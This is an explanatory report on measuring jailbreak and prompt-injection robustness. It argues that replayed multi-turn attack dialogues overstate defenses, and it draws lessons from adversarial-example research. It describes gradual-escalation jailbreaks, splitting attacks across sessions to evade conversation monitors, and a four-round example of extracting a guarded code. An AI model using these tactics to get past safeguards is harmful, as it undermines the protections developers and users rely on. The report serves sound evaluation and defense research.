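# Why benchmarks of multi-turn attacks overstate the robustness of AI defenses

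## What does a test built from attack dialogues measure?

Developers of large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, add protections so that the models refuse some requests, such as help with building weapons or committing fraud. Researchers often test these protections with stored conversations in which somebody attacked a model. They send the same messages to the model under test and measure the attack success rate (ASR), the share of conversations in which it produces what it should have refused. Whether a low ASR means that a system can withstand attackers, as people tend to assume, depends on where the conversations came from and what the attacker could do during the test.

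### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce what its developer forbids. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies it as a direct prompting attack, meaning the attacker is the person typing to the model.

In a prompt injection the attacker is somebody else. An assistant that reads email or browses the web takes in text that strangers wrote, and a stranger can hide instructions there to divert it from the user's task. OpenAI, in *Understanding prompt injections*, describes the source as a third party, neither the user nor the AI. The attack is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence on a web page can affect it much as a sentence from the user would. Often the user is the victim. (NIST also applies the term to overriding instructions that users type themselves, and calls the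 third-party kind "indirect". OpenAI's narrower usage is simpler.)

### Why attackers spread a request over several messages

In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of review in security research), Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026) examined 45 multi-turn jailbreak methods. They count an attack as multi-turn if the attacker sends at least two messages and gets replies to them, or coordinates several conversations toward one goal. A single message with an invented dialogue pasted into it does not qualify. In all of these methods, no single message reveals the whole aim.

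Spreading an attack over several turns helps the attacker because a model answers each message in light of everything before it. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) represents the reply at turn *t* as *r*ₜ = *M*(*q*ₜ | *H*ₜ₋₁), where *M* is the model, *q*ₜ the attacker's latest message and *H*ₜ₋₁ the conversation so far. The model can therefore refuse a message in one conversation and answer the same message in another. Attackers use the early turns to set up a harmless-looking context, so the model may already have accepted part of the framing by the time the request becomes specific. Many protections also work best when the harmful intent is explicit in a single message.

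Gradual attacks seem to succeed mostly because of how the attacker orders the conversation, not because long conversations make a model less likely to refuse. Li and colleagues compared three approaches on the same requests: asking outright, asking repeatedly with small rewordings, and working up to the request from safe topics. The success rates were 12%, 18% and 71% on GPT-4o, and 5%, 9% and 44% on Llama-3.3-70B. The repeated and gradual approaches produced conversations of similar length, so length alone seems to explain little of the gain. The study tested older models and a single escalation method, and the size of the effect may well differ elsewhere.

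### What stands in the way

In safety training, the developer changes the model itself by training it to refuse certain requests. A protective prompt only adds standing instructions before the conversation. Anthropic tested its Mythos 5.1 model on claude.ai and found that safety instructions of this kind improved how the model handled harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests.

Filters are separate programs, often language models too, that inspect a model's inputs or outputs and block what looks harmful. NIST warns that attackers can also target the filter, and that it may fail on the same inputs as the model it guards. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), OpenAI compares a filter's task of detecting prompt injection to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

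A conversation monitor looks at more than the latest message. Li and colleagues distinguish monitors by how much they can see: one turn, one whole session, or several linked sessions. A monitor that sees only single turns is poorly suited to detecting an attack whose aim shows only across the conversation, and one that sees only single sessions will miss an attacker who splits the work across several sessions.

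The "target" in a test is the whole system the attacker faces, so a commercial chatbot's score may depend as much on its filters as on the underlying model.

### How a static benchmark comes about

A benchmark is static when its makers finalize the attacks before seeing the defense under test. They begin with a list of forbidden behaviors. For *MultiBreak*, a benchmark of 10,389 attack dialogues, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) pooled requests from five multi-turn and nine single-turn collections. They then removed near-duplicates and requests that proved harmless, leaving 3,010 requests.

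The test's results depend on whether the requests on this list are actually forbidden. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines ten requests about political activities that an earlier jailbreak study treated as forbidden. Answering would have clearly broken OpenAI's policy in one case, while seven cases were borderline and two were clearly permissible. If a model answers either of those two, the test records a successful attack even though the model followed the policy.

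Next the makers collect attacks that worked on some source model. People can write them, as they did for the 537 successful dialogues that Li, Han and colleagues released with *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*. Song and colleagues automated this step by training language models to write attacks of two to six messages. They ran the attacks against five source models and had several judges score the replies. They kept attacks that succeeded across enough pairs of model and judge, had another model rewrite those with mixed results, and discarded the rest. They then retrained the attack-writing models on the successes and repeated the cycle, which took the collection from 2,201 dialogues to its final size. Dialogues are therefore selected because they worked on models that existed when the makers built the benchmark.

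The makers then freeze the collection. To test a new target, an evaluator sends the recorded messages in order, waiting for a reply after each one. This procedure, called replay, uses the same next message even if the new target answers quite differently from the source model.

A judge then decides whether each attack achieved its goal. The judge can be a person, a simple rule that looks for refusal phrases, or a language model with written criteria. It only scores the test and doesn't stop attacks, as a monitor in the deployed product might. The evaluator divides the number of successes by the number of test cases to get the attack success rate (ASR). Some evaluators also allow retries. Song and colleagues report ASR for one, five and ten trials, counting a dialogue as a success if any of its trials succeeds.

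### Ten successes in 500 dialogues

Suppose a company replays 500 recorded attack dialogues against its new chatbot, once each, and the judge marks 10 of them as successful. The attack success rate (ASR) is 10/500, or 2%.

That 2% applies only to these 500 dialogues, this judge, and this version of the chatbot with its current settings and defenses. A different set of dialogues can give a very different number. Song and colleagues ran several sets against the same small Llama model with the same judge, so the model's safety did not change between sets. Their own starting set had an ASR of 10.77%, compared with 6.30% and 7.00% for two older benchmarks.

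The choice of judge can matter even more. Zhang and colleagues rescored the results of one gradual-escalation attack on GPT-5. The attack's success rate was 71.1% under its own judge but 12.0% when three judges had to agree.

At the low rates that defenders like to report, false alarms become a serious problem. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

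Here α is the true success rate, TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of failed attacks that it mistakes for successes. If α is zero and FPR is 2%, the company's test will show, on average, ten successes in 500 attacks for a chatbot that never failed. If the judge instead has no false alarms but misses half of the real successes, a measured rate of 2% means the true rate is 4%.

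The success rate also depends on what the evaluator counts. Suppose the 500 dialogues cover 100 forbidden behaviors, with five dialogues each. The attacks elicited 10% of the forbidden behaviors if the ten successes fall on ten different ones, but only 2% if they all fall on two. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that, despite the name, published attack success rates usually give the share of goals reached rather than the share of attacks that worked. Studies also differ in their turn limits and stopping rules. For reasons like these, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) decline to compare published multi-turn success rates directly in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies.

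Careful reporting can fix all of this. The larger difficulty is that readers of the company's report probably want to know what an attacker could get out of the chatbot, and may take the 2% as the answer. Chouldechova and colleagues would call the 2% a descriptive statement about the attacks the company ran. A statement about attacks in general is an inference, and it needs an account of attackers' goals, the resources and information they can use, and what counts as success, plus some reason to think the test cases represent all that.

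A 95% confidence interval around 10 in 500 runs from roughly 1% to 4%. This range accounts only for random variation among dialogues of the same kind. It does not apply to other kinds of attack, because the 500 dialogues are not a random sample of what attackers will send next month.

Attackers also don't choose dialogues at random. Somebody who learns which ten dialogues work has no reason to send the other 490. The 2% figure would be right for an unusual attacker who picks a dialogue blindly, sends it once, ignores every reply and then gives up. NIST says more generally in its guidance that current evaluations may underestimate what is possible for attackers "with more time, resourcing, or luck".

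A company can therefore learn more from a high success rate on old recorded attacks than from a low one. If the attacks often succeed and the judge is sound, the target has a real problem, since anyone could send the same messages. A low rate shows only that those particular messages rarely work.

### Three test conditions

How reassuring a low attack success rate (ASR) is depends mostly on what the attacker could do. Most published tests use one of three attacker conditions.

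| Condition | When the attack takes shape | What the attacker can use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded attacks | Before the test, usually against other models | Nothing from this target |
| Live attacker with a general method | During the test, by a method that predates the defense | The target's replies |
| Live attacker who knows the defense | During the test, by a method built around this defense | The target's replies and knowledge of how the defense works |

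An evaluator who uses recorded attacks replays a static benchmark. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) points out that, for prompt injection, such a benchmark measures whether a defense recognizes known injections but doesn't show what happens once the attacker rewrites them.

A live attacker with a general method, whether a person or a program, reads each reply before writing the next message and can back off, rephrase or start again. This attacker would use the same method against any target. A live attacker who knows the defense also adapts the method to it. If the defense is a filter that reads one message at a time, for instance, this attacker can plan the whole conversation around that limit. Researchers who attacked this way broke twelve published defenses in 2025. Researchers tend to call both kinds of live attack "adaptive",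 so it helps to check whether the attacker in a given paper adapted only the messages or the method as well.

The same attack method can be tested both through pre-generated attacks and live against a defense. In *DoubtProbe* (2026), a paper on a jailbreak defense of that name, the main comparisons use benchmark prompts and pre-generated attacks, including some from PAIR, an automated attack method. A separate experiment runs PAIR and two other attack programs live against the full defense, and the strongest of the three succeeds 22% of the time. The contrast between fixed and live attacks is sharper in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), where fixed attacks mostly failed against both models while live ones still got through.

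Researchers still have decent reasons to use recorded attacks. Every system faces the same messages, anyone can repeat the test, and running it takes few resources. Live attacks take enough resources that evaluators often test fewer cases. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* uses 420 cases for static attacks but only 40 for adaptive ones, drawn from cases where the target model was already vulnerable. Part of any gap between the two success rates could therefore come from the choice of cases.

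## What did research on adversarial examples teach about testing defenses?

Researchers who work on image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes, were finding overrated defenses years before ChatGPT appeared. They study adversarial examples: pictures changed so slightly that a person hardly notices, but which the classifier gets wrong. The attacker may change each pixel by only a small amount, often at most 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and wins if the classifier mislabels the picture. The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Unlike the ASR, it is higher when the defense is better.

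Attackers mostly find these changes by calculation. Developers train a classifier by adjusting its internal weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to raise the loss. The gradient shows, for every pixel, which direction of change raises the loss fastest. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats one update:

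xᵢ₊₁ = Proj( xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y)) )

Here xᵢ is the picture after i steps, y is the correct label, L is the loss and α is the step size. Proj pulls back any pixel that has moved beyond the limit. Researchers call this a white-box attack because the attacker needs full access to the classifier.

### Ten detectors

By 2017 most attempts to make classifiers label altered pictures correctly had failed, and several groups tried to detect such pictures instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from seven papers against attackers with three levels of knowledge. A zero-knowledge attacker doesn't know there is a detector. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detection method but has no access to the trained detector, and a perfect-knowledge attacker has access to both.

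Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their authors believed even against the zero-knowledge attacker, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. With perfect knowledge of the detectors, they evaded all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as handwritten digits. One of the ten had caught 98.5% of altered digits when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker targeted the network with the detector built in, every attack succeeded, with changes to the picture only about 10% larger.

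Another detector relied on a statistical difference between real and altered images of digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border pixels, which are almost always exactly zero in that dataset and which existing attacks happened to change. The detector was recognizing a side effect of the attacks it was tested on, and an attacker can avoid that side effect.

Testing against an attacker who knows the defense follows Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography: a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, allow the defender a small secret, like an encryption key, if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Hiding more than that may not help much anyway. Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy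 of one detector on different data and built altered pictures against the copy, and 98% of these also fooled the original. (Researchers call this transfer: an attack works on a target other than the one it was developed against.)

A replayed attack dialogue comes from what Carlini and Wagner called a zero-knowledge attacker, one who doesn't know the defense exists. They included this attacker only to show that some detectors failed even against it, and they later asked people to stop citing their paper to justify tests that use it.

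### Gradient masking

A defense can also score well by making the gradient useless to the attacker. If the gradient is zero, random or misleading, PGD fails to find images that fool the classifier, even though they still exist within the allowed limit. Researchers call this gradient masking.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some of these used operations with no useful gradient, some added randomness that made each gradient estimate unreliable, and some used computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. The researchers broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

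Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of digits. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Brightness can usually change slightly without changing the row, as it does from 0.66 to 0.67, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. But a change from 0.69 to 0.71 alters the row, so an attacker can still change what the classifier receives. The paper that proposed the defense also introduced an attack for this kind of input, and the classifier kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color pictures.

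Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to get the classifier's answer, and replaced the encoding's steps with a smooth function only when computing the gradient. Accuracy fell to 0% under the same limit on pixel changes. The encoding had made the earlier attack fail without making the classifier any more robust.

The original results already suggested that the white-box attack was too weak. When the encoding was combined with adversarial training, accuracy was 80% under the white-box attack but only 67% on images prepared using a different model. An attacker with full access could also have used those images, so the true accuracy under attack was at most 67%. The ramp attack reduced it to 30%.

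Adversarial training was one of the two approaches in the study that did not mask gradients. The developer trains the classifier on attacks made against it as it learns:

θ* = arg min over θ of E[ max over |δ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the change δ, no larger than ε per pixel, that raises the loss most for the current weights θ. In the outer problem, the developer chooses weights that keep the average loss low despite such changes. In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum. The attack changes whenever the weights do, unlike a fixed set of altered images.

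The strength of the attack used during training also matters. The thermometer model trained against a weak one and kept 30% accuracy under attack, compared with about 47% for ordinary adversarial training in the same study.

### Adaptive tests that still missed

The share of defense papers that included adaptive attacks rose in response to the criticism, from almost none in 2017 to about a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then chose thirteen defenses from three leading conferences to cover a range of ideas, and circumvented all of them with existing techniques.

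The researchers who proposed the defenses had mostly tried to attack them, but not well enough. Many reused an "adaptive" attack that had broken an earlier defense, without considering what the new one required. Others stopped the attack too early or maximized a quantity that did not track its success. One defense passed its output through an exponential and then a logarithm, which cancel out mathematically but made the gradient numerically unstable. Once these two operations were removed, attacks broke the defense.

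k-Winners-Take-All is the purest case, because its authors masked the gradient on purpose. In each layer of the network it keeps only the largest values and sets the rest to zero, so tiny changes to the picture make the output jump. They reported 50.0% accuracy for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points near each picture, which smoothed out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

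No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, which automates much of the testing. It combines four attacks with fixed settings: two improved versions of projected gradient descent (PGD), one attack that looks for the smallest change that works, and a random search that uses no gradients. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 models without random components, and the exception differed by only 0.03 percentage points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. All nine randomized models also did worse than reported. The original evaluations had often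 used badly chosen step sizes, a loss function that some defenses can flatten, or too little variety in their attacks.

AutoAttack works like the previous section's live attacker with a general method, because it computes new pictures against each model. That was enough to expose most of the overstatement in reported robustness. Croce and Hein still present it as a minimum test, and the results for the defense k-Winners-Take-All show that a tailored attack can lower accuracy further. AutoAttack reduced one version's accuracy from the reported 52.4% to 18.5%, while an attack that Tramèr and colleagues tailored to a similar version reduced accuracy to almost zero.

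Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) built *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack and had more than 120 evaluations by 2021. To address the objection that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, they restricted what people may submit. A model must have usable gradients, give the same answer every time, and run no optimization while it classifies. They argue that defenses that break these rules usually disable the attack without adding much robustness. The leaderboard also flags a model if the random search does noticeably better than the gradient attacks, and it lists any lower accuracy that outsiders achieve with adaptive attacks. The accuracy under attack of one flagged model, the version of k-Winners-Take-All above, fell from 18.5% to 7.4% when the organizers restarted the random search 30 times.

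This seems to work well for models that meet the rules. The top entry in 2021 had 66.58% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 66.56% under the best attack reported. *VanillaBench* (2026) still calls RobustBench the most widely used standardized benchmark of its kind, and says robust models remain substantially less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered pictures.

### The average attack and the best attack

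Two formulas separate what a static benchmark measures from what an attacker can achieve. Write D for the target, and let s be 1 if an attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. For n recorded attacks a₁ to aₙ, the static score is

static ASR = (1/n) · Σᵢ s(aᵢ, D)

Robustness depends on the best attack available for each of m cases, where a case x is a picture or a forbidden behavior:

best-attack ASR = (1/m) · Σₓ max over a in A of s(a, x, D)

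A contains every attack the attacker can afford, recorded or not, and the attacker chooses from it after learning what D is.

The static ASR can be near 0% while the best-attack ASR is near 100%. Suppose a benchmark has 50 recorded dialogues for each of 100 forbidden behaviors, and a new defense blocks 49 of the 50 for each behavior. The static ASR is 100 out of 5,000, or 2%, but the best-attack ASR is 100% because every behavior has a dialogue that works. Adding 50 failing dialogues per behavior would halve the static ASR to 1% without improving the defense. If the benchmark didn't include the dialogues that work, the static ASR would be 0% and the best-attack ASR would still be 100%.

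Croce and Hein's results contain real examples. These are the accuracies that two models kept under AutoAttack's four parts, with the average added:

| Attack | A model reported at 31.4% | k-Winners-Take-All, reported at 52.4% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PGD variant, usual loss | 89.5% | 40.0% |
| PGD variant, revised loss | 0.0% | 32.3% |
| Smallest change | 0.0% | 79.3% |
| Random search | 35.8% | 20.4% |
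| Average of the four | 31.3% | 43.0% |
| Best attack for each picture | 0.0% | 18.5% |

An evaluator who ran only the first attack would have rated the first model excellent. Against the second model, different attacks succeed on different pictures, so taking the best attack for each picture does more damage than using any single attack on all of them. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend counting the best attack for each picture.

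Evaluators can't try everything in A, and even for small networks and simple limits on pixel changes, computing the best-attack ASR exactly is intractable in general. A real test therefore gives only a lower bound on that ASR, and how close the bound is depends on how well the evaluator searches. Random testing is a poor way to search. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas an attacker may find it directly.

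### Working rules

Carlini and colleagues turned this experience into a long checklist, and Tramèr and colleagues added lessons from their thirteen attacks. Four rules matter most for the rest of this report.

- State the threat model, meaning the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. Without one, no experiment can properly contradict a claim of robustness. A usable claim might be "90% accuracy if no pixel changes by more than 0.031 and the attacker has full access."
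- Attack every component. If a detector guards a classifier, the attack has to fool both at once. Complicated defenses often rest on one or two parts, and aiming at those can make the attack simpler and stronger.
- Tune the attack to the defense, and don't trust the first failure. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack on one randomized detector left 60% of the altered pictures detected. They worked out why their objective suited this detector badly, changed it, and succeeded 98% of the time.
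- Check that a larger attack budget never helps the defense. Success should not fall when the attacker may change more of the picture, and it should reach 100% with no limit, since the attacker could then swap in another picture. If doubling the number of steps still raises success, the attack hadn't finished.

The last rule tests the evaluation more than the defense. If an evaluation fails it, the attack is broken, and a good score is little evidence that the defense is robust. Carlini and colleagues warn against following the list mindlessly, because an ineffective defense could pass every item and some of the strongest defenses do not pass them all.

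### What does not carry over to language

Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that language models have made defenses even harder to test. The rules for testing still apply, but they are now much less practical to follow.

The biggest loss in moving from images to text is the optimizer. Words can't be adjusted in small steps the way pixels can, so a gradient is a poor guide to which word to try next. There is also no formula for harmfulness to maximize, so automated attacks have often aimed at a stand-in, such as making the model begin with an agreeable phrase. Rando and colleagues describe the resulting search as close to random. A failed attack is therefore weaker evidence that a defense works. When AutoAttack fails on an image and the model follows RobustBench's rules, there is probably little left for another attack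 to find, but when an attack on a chatbot fails, an evaluator can't easily tell whether the defense was strong or the search was poor.

The budget check is also less informative for text. An attacker who can change pixels without limit can always succeed eventually, so a success rate below 100% means the attack is broken. With text, researchers rarely limit what the attacker may write, and no attack can make a model produce dangerous knowledge it lacks. An ASR that levels off at 60% could mean either that a better attack would succeed more often or that no attack could.

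Deciding whether an answer is harmful takes judgment, unlike checking whether a label is wrong, and a judge can make the same errors as the defense being tested. Rando and colleagues point out that a developer could use the benchmark's own judge as an output filter. The product would then be guaranteed a perfect score, even if it gave harmful answers that the judge misses.

Evaluators also have less control over what they test. Companies change closed models without notice and often patch them once somebody reports an attack, so an evaluator who repeats a test later may be testing a different system. RobustBench could exclude models that give varying answers, but evaluators can hardly exclude chatbots for this reason, because chatbots commonly vary their answers from one run to the next.

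Some researchers disagree that defending chatbots is harder than defending classifiers. They argue that a classifier must choose correctly among all its classes, while a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs whatever the context, which may be conceptually simpler. Others think layers of imperfect protection could be secure enough. Both groups could be right about building defenses, but neither argument gives evaluators a better way to find the best attack. To that extent, the case that evaluation has become harder seems sound.

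Rando and colleagues' strongest evidence is that, with language models, people were still better than algorithms at finding the worst inputs. With image classifiers, algorithms were better, and a defender could run the strongest known attacks overnight. But the comparison rests on work from 2024, when automated attacks were much weaker than those of 2026. Attack agents, which are language models that write an attack, read the reply and revise, do not need a gradient, and they may by now do part of the job that optimizers did for image classifiers.

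## How does an attack agent adapt to its target?

An attack agent sends a message, reads and scores the reply, and then continues, retries, restarts or stops. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes a loop of this kind as the common structure of most adaptive attacks. People do much the same when they try to persuade a chatbot.

### The parts of the loop

In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang and colleagues write turn *t* of the loop as four steps:

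qₜ ~ G(π, x, Hₜ₋₁, e₁ … eₜ₋₁)

rₜ = M(qₜ | Hₜ₋₁)

eₜ = E(rₜ, x)

aₜ = C(Hₜ, eₜ)

The second line is the earlier formula for the target's reply (q is a message, H the conversation so far). The other three lines describe the attacker, and x is the forbidden behavior it is after. The sign ~ means that the attacker draws its message at random from many it could have written, so two runs against the same target can go differently. An attack has five parts:

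- The judge, E, scores the reply. The score eₜ can be a yes or no, or a grade from 1 to 5.
- The strategy, π, is the general plan, such as an order of topics that leads from background to specifics.
- Message generation, G, turns the plan into the next message.
- Flow control, C, chooses the action aₜ: go on to the next turn, retry this one, roll back to an earlier turn or the beginning, or stop.
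- Refinement, U, rewrites a failed message when flow control orders a retry: qₜ ← U(qₜ, eₜ). The new version serves the same purpose in the conversation as the old one.

An attack agent can succeed much more often when it chooses its strategy separately from its wording. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to make a chatbot take back a correct answer in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*. The models' success rate rose from about 40% to almost 80% when they had to state a strategy before writing each message.

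An attack agent's progress also depends on the feedback it receives. A bare refusal shows only that a message failed, while a numerical score can show that one failed message came closer than another. When Nasr and colleagues attacked filters, their search program received the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) showed its attacker the target's replies but withheld the judge's scores, so that the attacker could not adapt to the judge instead of the target.

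### Offline and online generation

In offline generation the attacker writes the whole sequence of messages before the conversation starts:

(q₁, …, q_T) ~ G(π, x)

In online generation it writes each message after reading the replies so far, as in the loop above. (Huang and colleagues use the words differently. They call a method online only if it learns from the target's response to the very message it is writing, usually by retraining the attacking model. An agent that merely reads earlier replies counts as offline for them.)

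An attack that plans its messages in advance (offline generation) can still adapt somewhat. Three of the five attacks that Zhang and colleagues examined work this way, and all five can rewrite a failed message and try again. They can also draw a new plan for the next target.

Replaying a saved attack dialogue is an offline attack in which the attacker can never make a new plan, rewrite a message or roll back a turn. This is true even if an attacker originally wrote the dialogue online, because its messages respond to the source model's replies, not the new target's. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) also fixes the conversation history before sending the request. It leaves attackers who read replies and change later turns to future work, since testing them requires an interactive setup.

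### Three time scales

**Within a conversation**, the agent chooses each message based on the target's previous replies. The earlier messages also stay in the target's context, including any request that made the target more likely to refuse.

An attack agent can adapt **across fresh conversations**, because it remembers earlier attempts and the assistant does not. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tests this setup in 21 scenarios, where mock assistants guard made-up secrets or make decisions an attacker might want to influence. The attack agent gets up to 15 rounds and keeps its earlier messages, the replies and the scores, while the assistant starts each round in a new session. This seems to help the attacker. In a separate comparison on three of the scenarios, with the same instructions to the attacker, the attack succeeded in 31 of 54 cases when the assistant forgot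 earlier rounds and in 17 of 54 when it kept the conversation.

An agent can also return to an earlier point in a conversation. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) produce training data with an agent that can send a message, let the target continue, restore an earlier checkpoint, restart or finish. The agent retains what it found on abandoned branches, but each saved conversation follows a single path.

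Some of this knowledge is useful against other targets. *ASPIRE* (2026) describes an attack system with a memory that carries over between runs. The memory holds advice on how to search, such as when to give up on an approach that has stopped producing results, but it doesn't hold attack messages to replay. The advice can apply to many targets, while a message often fits only one assistant and its tools.

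**Across defenses**, the attacker redesigns the method and may replace any of its five parts. Nasr and colleagues did this with MELON, a defense against prompt injection that runs the model twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless summarizing task. If the model takes the same actions both times, MELON treats this as a sign that something the model read, rather than the user, is directing it. A general search program got past MELON 76% of the time with no information about how the defense worked. When the researchers added that information, the program soon found injections that took effect only in the normal run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

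Of the attackers in the earlier table of test conditions, the live attacker with a general method adapts on the first two time scales, and only the attacker who knows the defense adapts on all three.

A recorded dialogue can preserve some results of adaptation but not the ability to adapt. It contains the messages from one conversation, in an order that worked on the source model, and reflects lessons from earlier conversations only where they shaped those messages. Benchmark developers can instead save the whole search, as Jain and colleagues did, and replay all its rounds, but the saved messages still don't change in response to a new target. The recording also can't include a redesign of the attack for a defense that somebody builds later.

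### A dummy code in four rounds

Suppose a tester sets up a support assistant for an invented shop. Its instructions contain a dummy code that it must not reveal. The judge is a short program that checks each reply for the code, and the attack agent receives the replies and the judge's verdicts.

| Round | What the agent tries | What comes back | What the agent can infer | Next step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
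| 1 | A direct request for the code | A refusal that mentions a rule about codes | There is a code, and a rule protects it | Continue |
| 2 | A general question about returns | A full answer, including the step where staff use a code | The assistant will discuss procedures | Continue |
| 3 | A request for more detail about that step | A refusal that refers back to round 1 | The opening request may have spoiled the conversation | Restart |
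| 4 | In a new conversation, a routine task that involves the step, with no direct request | An ordinary answer that contains the code | The approach works if the direct request is left out | Stop |

The inference in round 3 could be wrong, since the wording of that message might have caused the refusal. The agent can easily check by starting a new conversation, because it still has a record of the first one and the assistant doesn't.

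If the tester adds this success to a benchmark, the benchmark stores only the message from round 4. It omits the reason the agent avoided a direct request and the three rounds it took to learn that reason.

Now suppose the shop adds a filter that blocks every reply containing the exact code. The agent could repeat its four rounds forever and the judge would never report a success. A tester who knows about the filter would change the goal to getting the code in a form the filter doesn't recognize. The tester would also have to change the judge, because it looks for the exact code and would miss it in any other form.

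### Automated attackers in late 2026

Attack agents now adapt on all three time scales. Reading replies, backtracking and restarting are standard features. Testers also no longer need a separate attacker for every goal. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) presents a model that writes attacks for new goals described in ordinary language.

Developers also train attackers by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for messages that succeed. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SEMA-Auto*, trained an attacker that reads the target's replies and decides when to stop. They retrained it separately against each of four well-defended models, and these versions succeeded on the first attempt for 38% to 80% of the requests in a standard collection.

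Redesigning attack methods is now partly automated, which Tramèr and colleagues thought in 2020 could not be done. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents with a library of more than thirty attack algorithms wrote and tested new ones that outperformed every algorithm in the library. Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning existing methods, and the agents did much worse without the library. The new algorithms require full access to a model's internals, which outsiders don't have for commercial chatbots. The agents ran on models from the first half of 2026, so agents running on newer models may well depend less on the library.

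### Refusals, cost and the judge

Many attack agents have had safety training themselves. In preliminary trials by Owiredu-Ashley, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. Owiredu-Ashley therefore trained a Llama model specifically to attack, but even this model refused three times in a pilot of 15 conversations, always when the target was Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the attacker refuses, the target receives nothing, so an evaluator who counts that turn as a failed attack makes the target look more resistant than it is. The Llama model had also learned from single messages, and during development it tended to drift away from its objective in long conversations.

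Limits on queries and computation restrict how far an automated attacker can search. Nasr and colleagues give the example of GCG, a well-known attack that uses gradients to search for a string of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) and takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each). The attackers that Huang and colleagues trained needed only a few thousand queries per task, but those queries did not help with the next task. These attackers also tended to settle on a single pattern that worked, so a high success rate could come from finding one weakness many times. Jain and colleagues stopped at 15 rounds to save computation, while the success rate was still rising.

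Training against one target may also do little to help an attacker against another. When Feng and colleagues trained their attacker only against a small Llama model, it succeeded on at most 10% of the same requests against the three well-defended models they tried. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, automated attackers were still less reliable than human ones.

The judge causes a subtler problem, because in many attack agents it both guides the search and decides when to stop. If the search ends at the first reply that the judge accepts, every additional attempt is another chance for a false alarm. If the judge's errors are independent and FPR is again its false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm over n attempts against a target that never fails is

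1 − (1 − FPR)ⁿ

If a judge has a false positive rate (FPR) of 2% and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly marks at least one failed attempt as a success is 2% for one attempt but about 26% for 15. Real errors are probably not independent, so the true figure could be lower, or higher if the agent learns what the judge tends to accept. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that correcting for false positives sharply lowered the success rates of several attacks. In one comparison, the attack that had looked strongest was the weakest after correction. The paper recommends collecting several apparently successful replies for each behavior instead of stopping at the first.

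Feng and colleagues let the attacker, rather than a judge, decide when it had succeeded. But they trained the attacker using a judge's scores as the reward, so it may have learned some of that judge's mistakes.

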